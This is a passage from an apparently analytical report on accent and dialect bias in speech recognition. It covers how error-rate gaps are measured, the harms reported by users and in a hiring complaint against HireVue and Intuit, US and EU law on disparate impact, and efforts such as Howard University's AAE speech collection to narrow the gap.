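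Recording conditions vary within CORAAL too. Mojarad and Tang date its Princeville interviews to 2003 and 2004 and its Rochester interviews to 2016 and 2017. Older recording equipment could therefore have contributed, alongside heavier use of AAE features, to the higher error rate that Koenecke and colleagues found in Princeville. The error rates alone can't show how much each contributed.

A hidden difference of this kind can create an apparent gap where none exists. Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021), in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, simulated two groups for whom a recogniser was equally accurate. They then added a nuisance factor, which could represent a poor microphone, that raised errors by about 11 per cent wherever it occurred. It affected 90 per cent of one group's sentences and 10 per cent of the other's. A standard comparison that ignored the factor found a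 statistically significant gap in 83 per cent of 1,000 simulated tests. Including the factor in the analysis cut this to 5 per cent, the share expected by chance. This correction works only if somebody noted which recordings the factor affected.

Equipment can also affect groups unequally. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that the compression in phone calls degrades women's speech more than men's. A test on phone calls could therefore show a gender gap that would not appear in a test on studio recordings.

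One remedy is to have everyone read the same text, as in Meta's Fair-Speech collection, but this leaves out dialect grammar. The recording procedure has to match too. Metzger and colleagues warn that quality and procedure vary in the Speech Accent Archive because many researchers made the recordings.

The people in each group can also differ in other ways. Whisper Large v3 had an error rate of 8.2 per cent for Fair-Speech participants whose first language was English and 3.8 per cent for those whose first language was Mandarin. Ginjala and colleagues attribute the difference to ethnicity, since a disproportionate share of the native English speakers were Black or Native American. That can't be the whole explanation, because Whisper's error rate for white speakers was 9.4 per cent.

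Age may partly explain why the two recognisers show different ethnic gaps. Whisper Large v3 did worst on people aged 46 to 65, with an error rate of 11.4 per cent, but Qwen3-ASR 1.7B did best on that age group, at 2.8 per cent. If the white participants were older than the Asian ones, age would affect the two recognisers' ethnic gaps differently. Ginjala and colleagues report each characteristic separately, so their results can't rule this out.

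Testing every group under identical conditions shows more clearly whether accent causes a gap in errors. But if one group of customers calls from noisier places or on cheaper phones, such a test will understate how many more errors they get in practice.

### Accent and race labels

Grouping speakers by race is reasonable in a study of how well a product serves Black customers, but it usually understates the gap for AAE, because not all Black Americans speak the dialect. Suppose a recogniser's error rate is 20 per cent for AAE speakers and 10 per cent for everyone else. If half of the Black speakers in the sample speak AAE, the average for Black speakers is 15 per cent, and the measured gap is 5 points instead of 10.

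Counting the dialect features in each person's speech avoids this problem, and Koenecke and colleagues did this for a sample of their recordings. Researchers have since built software that estimates the density of AAE features automatically, including in children's speech. Mojarad and Tang point out that a density score combines all the features, so it doesn't show which ones cause the errors.

Many accent figures come from Common Voice, where volunteers can describe their own accents. According to *Language technology practitioners as language managers* (2022), most contributors to the English recordings gave no accent, and the project did not ask about race or offer AAE as an accent option. Accent comparisons therefore cover only the minority who gave an accent. Any AAE speakers among them probably chose a general American label, which would raise the American error rate and make the gaps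 for other accents look smaller.

When people describe their accents in their own words, someone has to sort the answers into categories. For *The Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus* (2023), a linguist changed "Scottish (Fife)" to "Scottish English" and replaced answers such as "fluent" with a local label based on where the person had lived. The paper stresses that the labels are not definitive, because an accent is a matter of identity as well as sound.

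The choice of recordings within each accent label can matter more than the label itself. *Your Multimodal Speech Model Says I Have a Face for Radio* searched the Common Voice labels for words such as "india" and kept the 50 clips per accent that other volunteers had rated best. If listeners gave lower ratings to accents they found hard to follow, this procedure kept the speakers who were easiest to understand. That may be one reason Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors on clean audio for Indian speakers than for British ones.

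Researchers can group speakers more reliably by asking where they grew up and which languages they learned first. Publishing the original answers would let others group the speakers differently.

### Few speakers, many sentences

Accent tests often contain hours of speech from only a few people. The AppTek calls include ten African American speakers, so they provide ten independent pieces of evidence about African American accents, however many sentences each person spoke.

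Markl and Lai (2021), in *Context-sensitive evaluation of automatic speech recognition*, show how much error rates can vary between individuals. They scored Google's recogniser separately for 13 people who had recorded audio diaries in and around Edinburgh. The error rates for the six Scottish speakers were 21, 30, 36, 46, 55 and 89 per cent, an average of 46. The speaker with the 89 per cent rate used Scots words and made many false starts. Without that person, the average would be 38.

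The usual way to calculate a margin of error is the bootstrap. A program draws sentences at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the set contains, then recalculates the gap. It repeats this many times, and the middle 95 per cent of the results give the margin of error. The method assumes that the sentences are independent, but sentences from one person share a voice, an accent and often a microphone.

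Liu and colleagues tested the bootstrap on two simulated groups with the same true error rate. Each group had 100 speakers with 50 sentences each, and about one in six speakers had at least 1.5 times the typical error rate. The bootstrap reported a significant gap 43 per cent of the time, instead of the expected 5 per cent.

The simplest remedy is to resample speakers instead of sentences. For a group of ten, the program draws ten people at random, again allowing repeats, and uses all of each person's sentences. Any given speaker is missing from about 35 per cent of the draws. If one unusual voice causes the gap, the gap will shrink in those draws, making the margin of error wide. With very few speakers, the margin still tends to be too narrow, because ten people can't show how much a whole population varies.

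Liu and colleagues recommend a mixed-effects model, which estimates the effect of the group and the variation between individuals together:

log(expected errors) = log(number of words) + group effect + speaker effect + other factors

The gap between two groups is the difference between their group effects. A difference of 0.69 means that one group has twice as many errors per word as the other, because 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. The speaker effect is positive for people with more errors than is typical for their group and negative for people with fewer. The model assumes that speaker effects follow a bell curve and estimates its width from the data. If speakers vary a lot, the gap between groups has to be larger to count as significant. In the simulation, this method reported a false gap about 5 per cent of the time, as intended.

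The bootstrap and the mixed-effects model gave different answers when Liu and colleagues compared error rates for men and women on real recordings from the two LibriSpeech test sets. With the bootstrap, the error rate for men was significantly lower than for women on one set (a ratio of 0.86) and significantly higher on the other (1.34). The mixed-effects model gave similar ratios, 0.88 and 1.28, but neither difference was significant, because the confidence intervals (0.67 to 1.14 and 0.93 to 1.76) both included 1. The sets have only 40 and 33 speakers, so a few individuals probably caused the results to differ between them. Something similar may partly explain why Tatman found higher error rates for women and Koenecke and colleagues found higher ones for men.

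These results don't show that error rates are equal for men and women, because a margin of 0.93 to 1.76 is compatible with a rate 76 per cent higher for men. Only a test with more speakers could narrow that margin.

The mixed-effects model assumes that error counts follow a Poisson distribution, which suits errors that occur one at a time. This can be a problem with recent recognisers such as Whisper, which can get stuck in a loop and add dozens of errors to a single recording at once. Resampling speakers doesn't depend on that assumption.

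Counting the same sentence more than once also makes a result look more certain than it is. Mojarad and Tang give the example "They just told me the best idea", which has three words whose final consonant a speaker might drop. An analysis with one row for each such word includes this sentence's error rate three times. This repetition explains why most of the effect of dropped consonants on error rates disappeared when they counted each utterance once. When they used only utterances with one such word, the effect for the smaller wav2vec 2.0 model fell from 3.2 points to 0.9, which was not significant.

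### Absolute gap, ratio or error rate?

The choice of measure can change which recogniser looks fairest. The table is based on Ginjala and colleagues' results for four recognisers on Fair-Speech, whose participants belonged to seven ethnic groups. The last column is the highest group error rate divided by the lowest.

| Recogniser | Black speakers, WER (%) | White speakers, WER (%) | Black–white gap (points) | Black–white ratio | Highest group ÷ lowest group |
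|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 8.5 | 2.8 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Whisper Large v3 | 10.2 | 9.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| Granite Speech 8B | 12.1 | 7.6 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 41.6 | 26.3 | 15.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Qwen3-ASR made the fewest errors for Black speakers. Whisper had the smallest gap between Black and white speakers, whether measured as a difference or a ratio. By the ratio in the last column, wav2vec 2.0 was the fairest, although it got about four in ten of Black speakers' words wrong.

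Whisper's two ratios differ because they compare different groups. Its error rate was almost as high for white speakers as for Black speakers, so a study that included only those two groups would have found almost no gap. Its rate for Asian speakers was 3.3 per cent, the lowest of any group.

Ginjala and colleagues prefer the ratio of the highest group error rate to the lowest because it doesn't depend on the overall level of error, but they recommend reporting each group's error rate beside it. Although they describe Qwen3-ASR 1.7B as having the highest relative gap, five of the nine recognisers had a larger one by their own ratio.

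Ratios also depend on whether a researcher counts errors or correct words. Qwen3-ASR made three times as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers, but it got roughly 92 of every 100 words right for Black speakers and 97 for white speakers, a difference of about 6 per cent.

The choice of reference group matters as much as the formula. In *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition*, Patel, Hutiri and colleagues (2025) trained a small Whisper model further on recordings of native Dutch adults. Before and after this training, they tested it on recordings of people talking to a machine, who were native children, teenagers and older adults, and non-native teenagers and adults. The error rate fell for four of these five groups, and the groups' average error rate fell from about 56 to 49 per cent.

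Whether the training made the recogniser fairer depends on which group the others are compared with. Native adults on the phone, the standard group, improved far more than the others, from 54.1 to 22.7 per cent, so the average gap between them and the other groups grew from 1.6 to 25.9 points. But the average gap between native teenagers, the best of the five groups, and the other four shrank from 18.9 to 13.7 points.

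Chance also inflates any measure that compares the highest and lowest groups. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows mathematically that several such summary measures overstate the true differences. Suppose a recogniser's true error rate is 10 per cent for each of six accents, but small samples make each measured rate vary by about 2 points. The highest measured rate will typically be about 12.5 per cent and the lowest about 7.5, a ratio of about 1.7, even though the recogniser is equally accurate on all six accents.

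This affects Ginjala and colleagues' accent ratios, because some of their accent groups were small. It probably affects Metzger and colleagues' gaps too, because they measured the worst of up to 22 accents in each dataset. The worst accent's high error rate may be partly due to chance in who was recorded. One remedy is to pick the worst accent using half of the speakers and measure its error rate on the other half.

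### Dialect written by rule

Tests of language models often need the same text in two dialects. Rewriting text by hand is slow and expensive, so many researchers use software. Multi-VALUE, a well-known tool for English, applies grammatical rules to standard sentences. One rule for AAE, for example, removes "is" from "she is happy". The rules come from the features that eWAVE lists for each variety. The software always applies a rule if eWAVE rates the feature as pervasive, 60 per cent of the time if it is moderately common, and 30 per cent of the time if it is rare.

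Using rules to add dialect features to text keeps the content almost identical and lets a researcher vary the number of features to see whether accuracy changes. But the rules cover only grammar that somebody has described, and miss most vocabulary and conversational style. Real speakers also use more dialect features when they are relaxed and fewer when they are formal, so the features tend to occur together. If software applies each rule independently, a sentence that could contain one pervasive, one moderately common and one rare feature will contain all three 18 per cent of the time (1 × 0.6 × 0.3), regardless of the speaker or setting.

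These flaws can distort the results in either direction. The smaller drop on rule-generated AAE in the ReDial study suggests that such tests can understate the gap, while sentences that nobody would say could make it look larger than it is.

Another distortion arises when researchers train a model on rule-made dialect and then score its writing by counting the features that the rules insert. Han (2026), in *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*, measured this for five regional varieties of Korean. Han trained one copy of a language model on real dialect text and others on text that software had converted by rule, then calculated how much of the benefit of real data the rule-made data provided:

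recovery = (score with rule-made data − score without training) / (score with real data − score without training)

On a measure that counts regional words and endings, the model without training scored 0.034, the model with real data 0.141 and the best model with rule-made data 0.133, so rule-made data recovered 92 per cent of the gain from real data. On a related measure of whether the text matched the right region, recovery was 119 per cent, which would suggest that rule-made data works better than real data. When Han compared the models' sentences with ones that people had written, recovery was only 72 per cent.

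The word-counting measures gave such high figures because the software could insert every word and ending on the scoring list. Han tested this by removing a fifth of the words and endings from the rules and scoring new models only on the removed ones. With the same amount of training data, recovery on the first measure fell from 92 to 8 per cent, and on the second from 102 to 26. Measures that did not use the list changed by at most 3.3 points. The models had mostly learned the particular forms in the rules.

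Han studied Korean, used one base model and had no human judges, so the size of the effect in English is unknown. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the language being Korean. If researchers train a model on Multi-VALUE's output to narrow a dialect gap and then test it on more of that output, they may report an improvement that real speakers would never notice. Testing on rules left out of training would reveal this problem, and testing on text by native speakers would be better still.

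### Comparing machines with people

Human transcribers make mistakes too, so a recogniser's error rate is easier to interpret next to a human one. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) traces the usual human benchmark to a 2017 study, the first to claim that a recogniser transcribed conversation as accurately as people do. In that study, the human transcribers had error rates of 5.9 per cent on one set of recordings and 11.3 per cent on another, and the recogniser had rates of 5.8 and 11 per cent. Later studies have cited about 6 per cent as the human error rate.

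That benchmark doesn't apply to every variety of English. Transcribers may find unfamiliar accents harder, and Heuser and colleagues' professional transcripts of AAE differed from one another by 10 to 20 per cent. A recogniser with an error rate of 10 per cent against one of those transcripts would be as close to it as another professional's transcript was. Much of the disagreement was about style, though, so a 10 per cent difference doesn't mean that people misheard one word in ten.

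Human listeners can also help locate the source of a gap. If they transcribe two groups equally well and a recogniser doesn't, the recordings were clear enough and the software is at fault. *Investigating Accent Bias in AI Intelligibility of L2 English Accents* (2026) compared Apple's Siri and Google Assistant with five human experts on English exam answers by 40 people whose first languages were Arabic, Chinese, Korean and Spanish. The assistants' accuracy varied with the speaker's first language, but the experts' did not.

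With about ten speakers per language, the test could have missed a modest difference in the experts' results. The experts were also probably used to second-language speech, and a less experienced listener might have found some accents harder than others. The right comparison depends on whom the software would replace, which in a call centre is an ordinary member of staff rather than a linguist.

A transcriber's accuracy depends on time and context as well as skill. Several researchers checked each CORAAL transcript and could listen to the whole interview, while the companies' transcribers received only a section of the recording. A person working quickly on a short clip works under conditions closer to those of most recognisers, but a careful transcript gives a better estimate of what the speaker said.

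For African American English (AAE), the most useful test would be to have the same people transcribe interviews with Black and white speakers, then compare the gap in their error rates with a speech recogniser's. If the transcribers' gap were just as large, poor recordings or unfamiliarity with the dialect could explain both. If it were much smaller, better software could in principle close most of the recogniser's gap.

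## What do the errors cost people, and what does the law say?

Researchers have documented that recognition errors waste people's time and effort and lower their confidence. They have much less evidence that the errors keep anyone from getting a job, proper medical care or a fair trial. People who warn of these harms usually infer them from high error rates, and a large test of automatically scored job interviews did not find such harm. American discrimination law mostly concerns outcomes, such as whom an employer hires, so an unequal error rate is at most one step in a legal claim.

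### Repeating, rephrasing and self-blame

Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, asked 30 African Americans to keep a two-week diary of their use of dictation and voice assistants. Participants answered questions after using the software, recorded short videos and re-enacted an experience that had gone badly. Twenty-eight said they had changed the way they spoke to get better results. Errors left 23 participants frustrated, 15 angry and 10 anxious. Siri called the wrong person for one participant, and another's message came out with the opposite meaning, which wasted somebody else's time.

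The researchers used a screening survey to select only people who had experienced errors and believed that the way they spoke was the cause, so these counts do not describe African Americans in general. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers acknowledge that calls to the wrong contact may be just as common among other users.

Mengesha and colleagues also conclude that African Americans attribute errors to their race rather than to the system, but this is a stronger claim than their participants' answers support. Most participants blamed the technology, for instance because its designers had not prepared it for accents or slang, and five blamed the way they had spoken. Six of the 30 thought of race when an error occurred. When asked directly whether they had to change their speech because the technology doesn't understand people of their racial group, 15 of 28 agreed and 9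 disagreed.

In a larger study five years later, *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) questioned 215 people in four places, by interview or online form. The speakers were mostly Black in Atlanta, Black or French Creole on the Gulf Coast, largely Caribbean Hispanic or Black in Miami Beach, and mostly Native American in Tucson. The table shows what share chose each answer from a list.

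| Answer | Atlanta (%) | Gulf Coast (%) | Miami Beach (%) | Tucson (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated what they had said | 87 | 75 | 84 | 84 | 83 |
| Felt excluded by culture, ethnicity or race | 44 | 52 | 63 | 72 | 53 |
| Stopped using the technology | 48 | 36 | 56 | 80 | 50 |
| Found it physically effortful | 28 | 38 | 40 | 60 | 37 |
| Felt self-conscious about their speech | 17 | 36 | 26 | 44 | 27 |

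Outside Atlanta, where the form listed more ways of changing one's speech, about 7 in 10 said they spoke louder or more slowly. "I put on my white voice when I use it," one Gulf Coast participant said. The title of a 2022 study of Black older adults who used a voice assistant for health questions, *It's Kind of Like Code-Switching*, also compares such changes to switching between varieties of English.

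Several people blamed themselves even though they knew the software was at fault. A Navajo speaker in Tucson said they always wondered what they had done wrong and never thought the system needed fixing. An Atlanta participant said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language."

Liang and Wassink take the 50 per cent who stopped using the technology to mean people who gave it up completely. That can't be true of most of them, because everyone in the study reported using voice technology regularly. Many probably stopped using it for one task, or stopped using one product. The Tucson figures come from 25 people, so each person accounts for 4 percentage points.

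This study had no comparison group either, and everybody sometimes has to repeat a command. These speakers probably do so more often, since unusable transcripts were far more common for Black speakers than for white speakers in Koenecke and colleagues' interviews. But neither user study measured how accurately the software transcribed its participants' speech, so neither can show how much frustration a given error rate causes.

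The studies do establish a burden on speakers that the word error rate leaves out. If a speaker of AAE switches to mainstream US English and the recogniser gets every word right, the error rate for that recording is zero. A company that tests its product on recordings of real customers will underestimate the problem, because some customers have adapted their speech and others have stopped using the product.

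### Automatically scored job interviews

Software that scores recorded job interviews often works from a transcript, so a transcription error could lower a candidate's score. In Australia, the researcher Sheard interviewed 18 human resources professionals, 13 of whom had used AI in recruitment. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, one vendor in the research gave its own word error rate as under 10 per cent for English speakers in the United States and 12 to 22 per cent for non-native speakers with accents from other countries. These error rates don't measure whether hiring was unequal.

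Hickman, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection*, tested whether bias in speech recognition leads to bias in interview scores. They used two sets of mock video interviews, with 1,014 and 414 participants, and obtained one human and four automatic transcripts of each interview. They then trained models to score the interviews from each kind of transcript. The commercial recognisers were biased in nearly all the comparisons between second-language and other speakers, Black and white interviewees, people of colour and white interviewees, and men and women.

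To look for bias, the researchers checked whether the model's scores followed the observed scores (the ratings the model was meant to reproduce) equally closely in each group. They also checked whether the gap between groups' average scores was the same in both sets of scores. For example, if second-language speakers averaged 0.2 points below other interviewees in the observed scores but 0.5 points below them in the model's scores, the model would have added a penalty of 0.3 points. The researchers found no meaningful bias with either check.

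One possible reason is that a scoring model uses everything a person says in an interview, so a few scattered wrong words make little difference. The models also learned from the same kind of transcript they later scored, which may have led them to ignore common errors. A company that trained its model on accurate human transcripts and then used it to score a speech recogniser's transcripts could get a different result.

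Averages can also hide harm to a few people. If one applicant in twenty gets a useless transcript, the group's average score may barely change, but that applicant has no chance. The observed scores may also be unfair, because human interviewers tend to rate people with non-standard accents lower. A model that matched such ratings perfectly would reproduce the penalty. Hickman and colleagues' result is good evidence that transcription errors needn't add to bias in scores, but it doesn't show that the scores are fair.

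### The complaint against HireVue and Intuit

*Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), describes how speech recognition may have harmed D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman who speaks English with a deaf accent. D.K. worked for Intuit, the maker of the tax software TurboTax. In 2024, after three seasons supporting a team of about 400 tax advisers, she applied for promotion to seasonal manager. Intuit asked her to record a video interview on a platform run by HireVue, a hiring technology company.

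The ACLU alleges that parts of the interview had no subtitles and that Intuit did not provide the human-written captions D.K. had requested. Intuit then rejected D.K. and sent feedback that included advice to "practice active listening".

In the complaint, the ACLU's lawyers infer that HireVue's platform was likely to misrepresent D.K.'s answers, but they don't cite a transcript of those answers. They say that one system transcribes the answers, a second interprets the text and a third scores it, and argue that bias at each stage can compound. For the transcription stage, they rely on studies of other speech recognisers, including Koenecke and colleagues' and one in which about every other word was wrong for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers.

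Both companies reject the complaint. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told the trade publication HR Dive that Intuit "did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment". If that is right, an automatic score cannot be the reason D.K. was denied the promotion, though the allegations about captions would remain. Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates.

The complaint's second allegation is more direct evidence about recognition errors. Intuit used software to measure how closely its staff followed scripts on customer calls. D.K. received low scores and learned after meeting a manager that the software had not recognised all the words. According to the ACLU, Intuit moved D.K. from phone calls to text chat instead of correcting the measure. Customers had given D.K. good ratings, which suggests that they understood the words the software missed. The harm seems to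 have been limited at the time, because D.K. still received bonuses every year and won a promotion in 2021, but the ACLU argues that the low scores may have counted against D.K. in 2024.

D.K. filed the complaint with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which investigate discrimination. A complaint is an allegation rather than a finding.

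### Medical records

Errors in medical notes can be dangerous whoever is speaking. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* (2026), a review of research on automatic clinical notes, concludes that the software is not accurate enough to use without supervision. It cites an evaluation in which speech recognition had a word error rate of about 7.4 per cent, compared with 0.4 per cent for professional transcription. Many of the errors were clinically significant, such as wrong drug names or measurements. Other persistent errors involved negation or left and right, where one wrong word can reverse the meaning.

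Conversations are harder to transcribe than dictation. *Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori and colleagues, 2024) tested four recognisers on Black and white patients talking with nurses during home visits. The most accurate, Amazon's general-purpose service, had an average word error rate of 59 per cent and a median of 39 per cent. Whisper's median was 84 per cent. Amazon's error rate was 86 per cent on remarks of fewer than five words and 37 per cent on those of more than eleven. In many short remarks the software had the right words but assigned them to the wrong speaker, which matters when, for example, a nurse asks about chest pain and the patient answers "no".

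With errors this common, patients in general have reason to want a person to check the notes. Speakers of AAE or Indian English probably have more reason than most, because error rates for their speech are much higher in other settings. But applying those results to medicine is still an inference. To show that dialect harms patients, a study would have to trace the errors into the notes and then into treatment, for instance by counting wrong drug names in the records of patients with different accents. Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) reports that some hospitals have people double-check automatic notes, which could catch such errors if the reviewer can hear the recording.

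### Courts and police

Human transcribers already make consequential errors with AAE. In *Testifying while Black* (2019), Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues tested Philadelphia court reporters on everyday sentences in AAE. Court reporters must be certified as at least 95 per cent accurate, but these reporters consistently fell short of that. Some of their errors changed the record of who had done what.

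Courts can also misjudge a witness whose words they have on record. Rickford and King (2016) studied the testimony of Rachel Jeantel, a speaker of AAE and a main prosecution witness in the 2013 trial of George Zimmerman for killing Trayvon Martin. They argue that jurors discounted her testimony because they were unfamiliar with the way she spoke and prejudiced against it. A perfect transcript would not have removed the prejudice.

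Axios reports that American courtrooms now use speech recognition to transcribe proceedings. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, warned in the article that errors could put false information into criminal cases, but the article gives no example of this happening. Her concern is plausible, especially for police interviews, where a suspect's account may depend on a few words. In Harrington and colleagues' transcripts of British men with non-standard accents, most of the wrong words changed the meaning.

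A recogniser could also make the court record more accurate. If a court reporter gets one word in six wrong for a speaker of AAE and a recogniser gets one in ten wrong, the recogniser is better for that speaker, even if it gets only one in twenty wrong for white witnesses. The court would still need to keep the recording so that either side could challenge the transcript.

### When the law protects an accent

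The main American law against discrimination at work, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, covers race and national origin but doesn't mention accent. Courts treat accent as closely tied to national origin, and an employer may base a decision on accent only if it materially interferes with the job. In *Fragante v. City and County of Honolulu* (1989), a Filipino man scored highest of 721 people on a written test for a clerk's job. He still lost the case, because the job involved constant talk with the public and his interviewers had found him hard to understand.

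That test concerns whether people can understand a speaker, so a recogniser's errors are weak evidence for an employer. Software may mistranscribe an applicant whom customers understand easily. The test also doesn't help every speaker. AAE doesn't fit easily under national origin, so its speakers would more naturally claim race discrimination, and a white American marked down for a Southern accent would probably struggle to make either claim.

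Courts have sometimes required institutions to take AAE into account. In 1979 a federal court in Michigan ruled for eleven Black children whom an Ann Arbor school had wrongly placed in special education after failing to recognise their dialect. Mengesha and colleagues describe the case, though they attribute the ruling to the state's supreme court while listing it as the federal court's. The ruling concerned schools' duties to pupils and did not address employers or software.

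### From an unequal error rate to a legal claim

A company that uses one recogniser for everyone rarely intends to discriminate, so a claim would usually rest on disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its effects. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026), a Courthouse News Service report, outlines how such claims have worked. The person suing must show that a specific practice caused a significant statistical disparity. The employer can answer that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose, but the person suing can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

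Federal guidelines from 1978 gave a rule of thumb for the first step. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's, that is evidence of a disparity. Suppose 100 native speakers and 100 second-language speakers take an automatically scored interview, and 50 native speakers and 35 second-language speakers pass. The second-language speakers' pass rate is 70 per cent of the native speakers', which is below four-fifths.

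Error rates aren't part of this calculation, but they matter when the applicants have to show what caused the disparity. If second-language speakers' transcripts contained twice as many errors but the speakers passed at the same rate as other applicants, as Hickman and colleagues' results suggest could happen, there would be no hiring disparity to sue over. But federal disability law also bars selection criteria that screen out an individual because of a disability, so D.K. would not need statistics about deaf applicants to make that part of the case.

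The HireVue complaint went to agencies rather than a court, so it has not produced a judicial ruling on unequal error rates. The best-known lawsuit over AI in hiring, against the software company Workday, won't settle the matter either, because it isn't about speech. It concerns tools that allegedly discriminate against older, minority and disabled applicants, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants* (2026).

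### The retreat of federal enforcement

In early 2025 the EEOC withdrew its documents on AI and discrimination at work, after President Donald Trump ordered agencies to roll back oversight of AI. In April 2025 another executive order told agencies to make disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. The law did not change. The law firm Husch Blackwell, cited by HR Dive, advises that employers remain liable for disparate impact even when an outside vendor built the tool.

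The Justice Department went further in June 2026. Its Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional because they allowed liability for effects alone, whatever the employer's likely intent. In Knappenberger's account, the office would change each step of a claim:

- An employer would only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose.
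- The person suing would have to show that the practice itself, and not some outside factor, caused the disparity.
- Any alternative would have to serve the employer's purpose equally well.

A claim about a recogniser would be hard to win under these conditions. Automatic transcription is convenient, and an employer could argue that human transcripts, which are slower and more expensive, do not serve its purpose equally well. The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind the courts, and Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026), from SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, reports that the EEOC approved a final rule rescinding the 1978 guidelines in December 2026. Applicants can still sue, but they can expect less help from the EEOC, which would once have investigated for them.

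### State and city rules

California, by contrast, has rules that apply its existing discrimination law to software that makes or assists hiring decisions. The rules, which took effect on 1 October 2025, state that software that analyses an applicant's tone of voice may discriminate by race, national origin or disability. Employers must keep the software's data for four years, which could give an applicant records to examine in a dispute like D.K.'s. California also puts the burden on the employer to prove that an accent materially interferes with the job.

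New York City has required audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, and employers must tell candidates before using the tools. The audits compare results by sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool could pass even if it scored second-language speakers lower. HR Dive also mentions laws in Colorado and Illinois.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sorts systems by risk and puts most of its duties on the high-risk ones, which include software for evaluating job candidates and students. For these high-risk systems, Article 13 requires that users be able to interpret the output, and Article 14 requires human oversight (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025, *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*).

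Oversight works only if the overseer can detect errors, and a recruiter can't do that from a fluent transcript alone. Teodorescu and colleagues add that people tend to rely too heavily on a system's output. To oversee a speech system meaningfully, a person would need the recording and time to listen to it.

Teodorescu and colleagues mainly criticise the Act for requiring fairness without defining how to measure it. The instructions for a high-risk system must state, where appropriate, how well it performs for specific groups, but the Act doesn't specify whether a provider should report an absolute gap, a ratio or separate error rates. That choice can determine which product looks fairest, as the comparison of recognisers on Fair-Speech showed. The Act also doesn't specifically require providers to report performance by accent.

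Under the EU AI Act as passed in 2024, the duties on hiring and education software were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. Some speech recognisers may avoid the duties altogether, because the Act exempts systems that perform only a narrow procedural task. A vendor could argue that transcribing an interview for a human recruiter is such a task, even though the recruiter may rely on the transcript without hearing the interview.

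## Can the gap be closed, and at what price?

Developers can narrow the gap, but nobody has shown that they can close it across many accents and dialects. The most dependable remedy is to train a recogniser further on speech from the group it serves badly, and this works best on speech that resembles the new training recordings. The extra training can cause more errors for other speakers, worse results on other kinds of speech, or less privacy for the people who supply the recordings. Bigger models alone are not enough, because they have reduced errors for everyone but still make more for some groups than for others.

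### Recording more African American English

Natural AAE is hard to collect from voice products because many Black users switch towards mainstream US English when they talk to a device, as Heldreth (2023), a researcher at Google, explained in *A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices*. Privacy rules also limit what Google can do with recordings of these users' requests.

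Heldreth was announcing Project Elevate Black Voices, in which Howard University, a historically Black university, collects AAE speech with Google's funding. The team held events in several cities, where local Black panellists discussed AI with the audience, and then invited people to record themselves for three weeks. More than 530 African Americans in 32 states answered questions such as "What are your hobbies?" and received up to $599 each, according to Washingtonian's *How Howard University Is Helping Tech Understand Black Speech* (2025). A Black-owned company transcribed the answers with advice from Howard's AAE specialists, which should reduce the risk of transcripts that change the speaker's grammar to standard English.

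The result is 600 hours of speech, a little over an hour per person. That is nearly four times as much as CORAAL, but less than 0.1 per cent of the audio used to train Whisper. Howard University owns the collection and controls its licensing, and Google has the right to use it in its products. When Howard released it in June 2025, only researchers at historically Black colleges and universities could apply for access, though Howard may admit others later.

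Howard and Google published no error rates with the release, so the project's effect on recognition is unknown. Participants may have spoken more formally in a university's recordings than they would at home, though the team encouraged them to draw on their own experiences and regional dialects.

*A Fine-tuned ASR Model for Historical American Dialect Recordings* (2026) reports that further training Whisper on old interviews from the American South reduced its word error rate by an average of 37 per cent on recordings of the same kind, and also improved its accuracy on CORAAL. But the original Whisper models generally remained more accurate on Common Voice, where people read sentences aloud.

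Web text is a poor substitute for such collections. *Data Caricatures* (2025) points out that the AAE in web data can include many hip hop lyrics, which do not necessarily reflect how people talk.

### Finding dialect speech in existing recordings

In 2023, before Howard had finished collecting, Google tried a cheaper method on its own voice-search recordings. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* describes the steps:

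1. The researchers trained a classifier to detect AAE, using about 43 hours of it from CORAAL and YouTube, along with other American speech for contrast.
2. They ran the classifier on voice-search requests that nobody had transcribed. With the help of rough location data, they picked 8.4 million requests that were probably in AAE, or 1.8 per cent of the collection.
3. A larger recogniser transcribed these requests.
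4. They trained a smaller recogniser further on the transcripts.

The method saves the cost of human transcribers, but the smaller recogniser also learns any mistakes that the larger one makes on AAE.

The researchers also compared requests from southern states, where AAE is more common, with requests from the 70 largest metropolitan areas. The table shows error rates for southern AAE and mainstream US English.

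| Further training on AAE requests from | Requests (millions) | Mainstream, WER (%) | AAE, WER (%) | Absolute gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 1.3 |
| The South and large cities | 8.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Large cities only | 5.5 | 5.4 | 6.3 | 0.9 |
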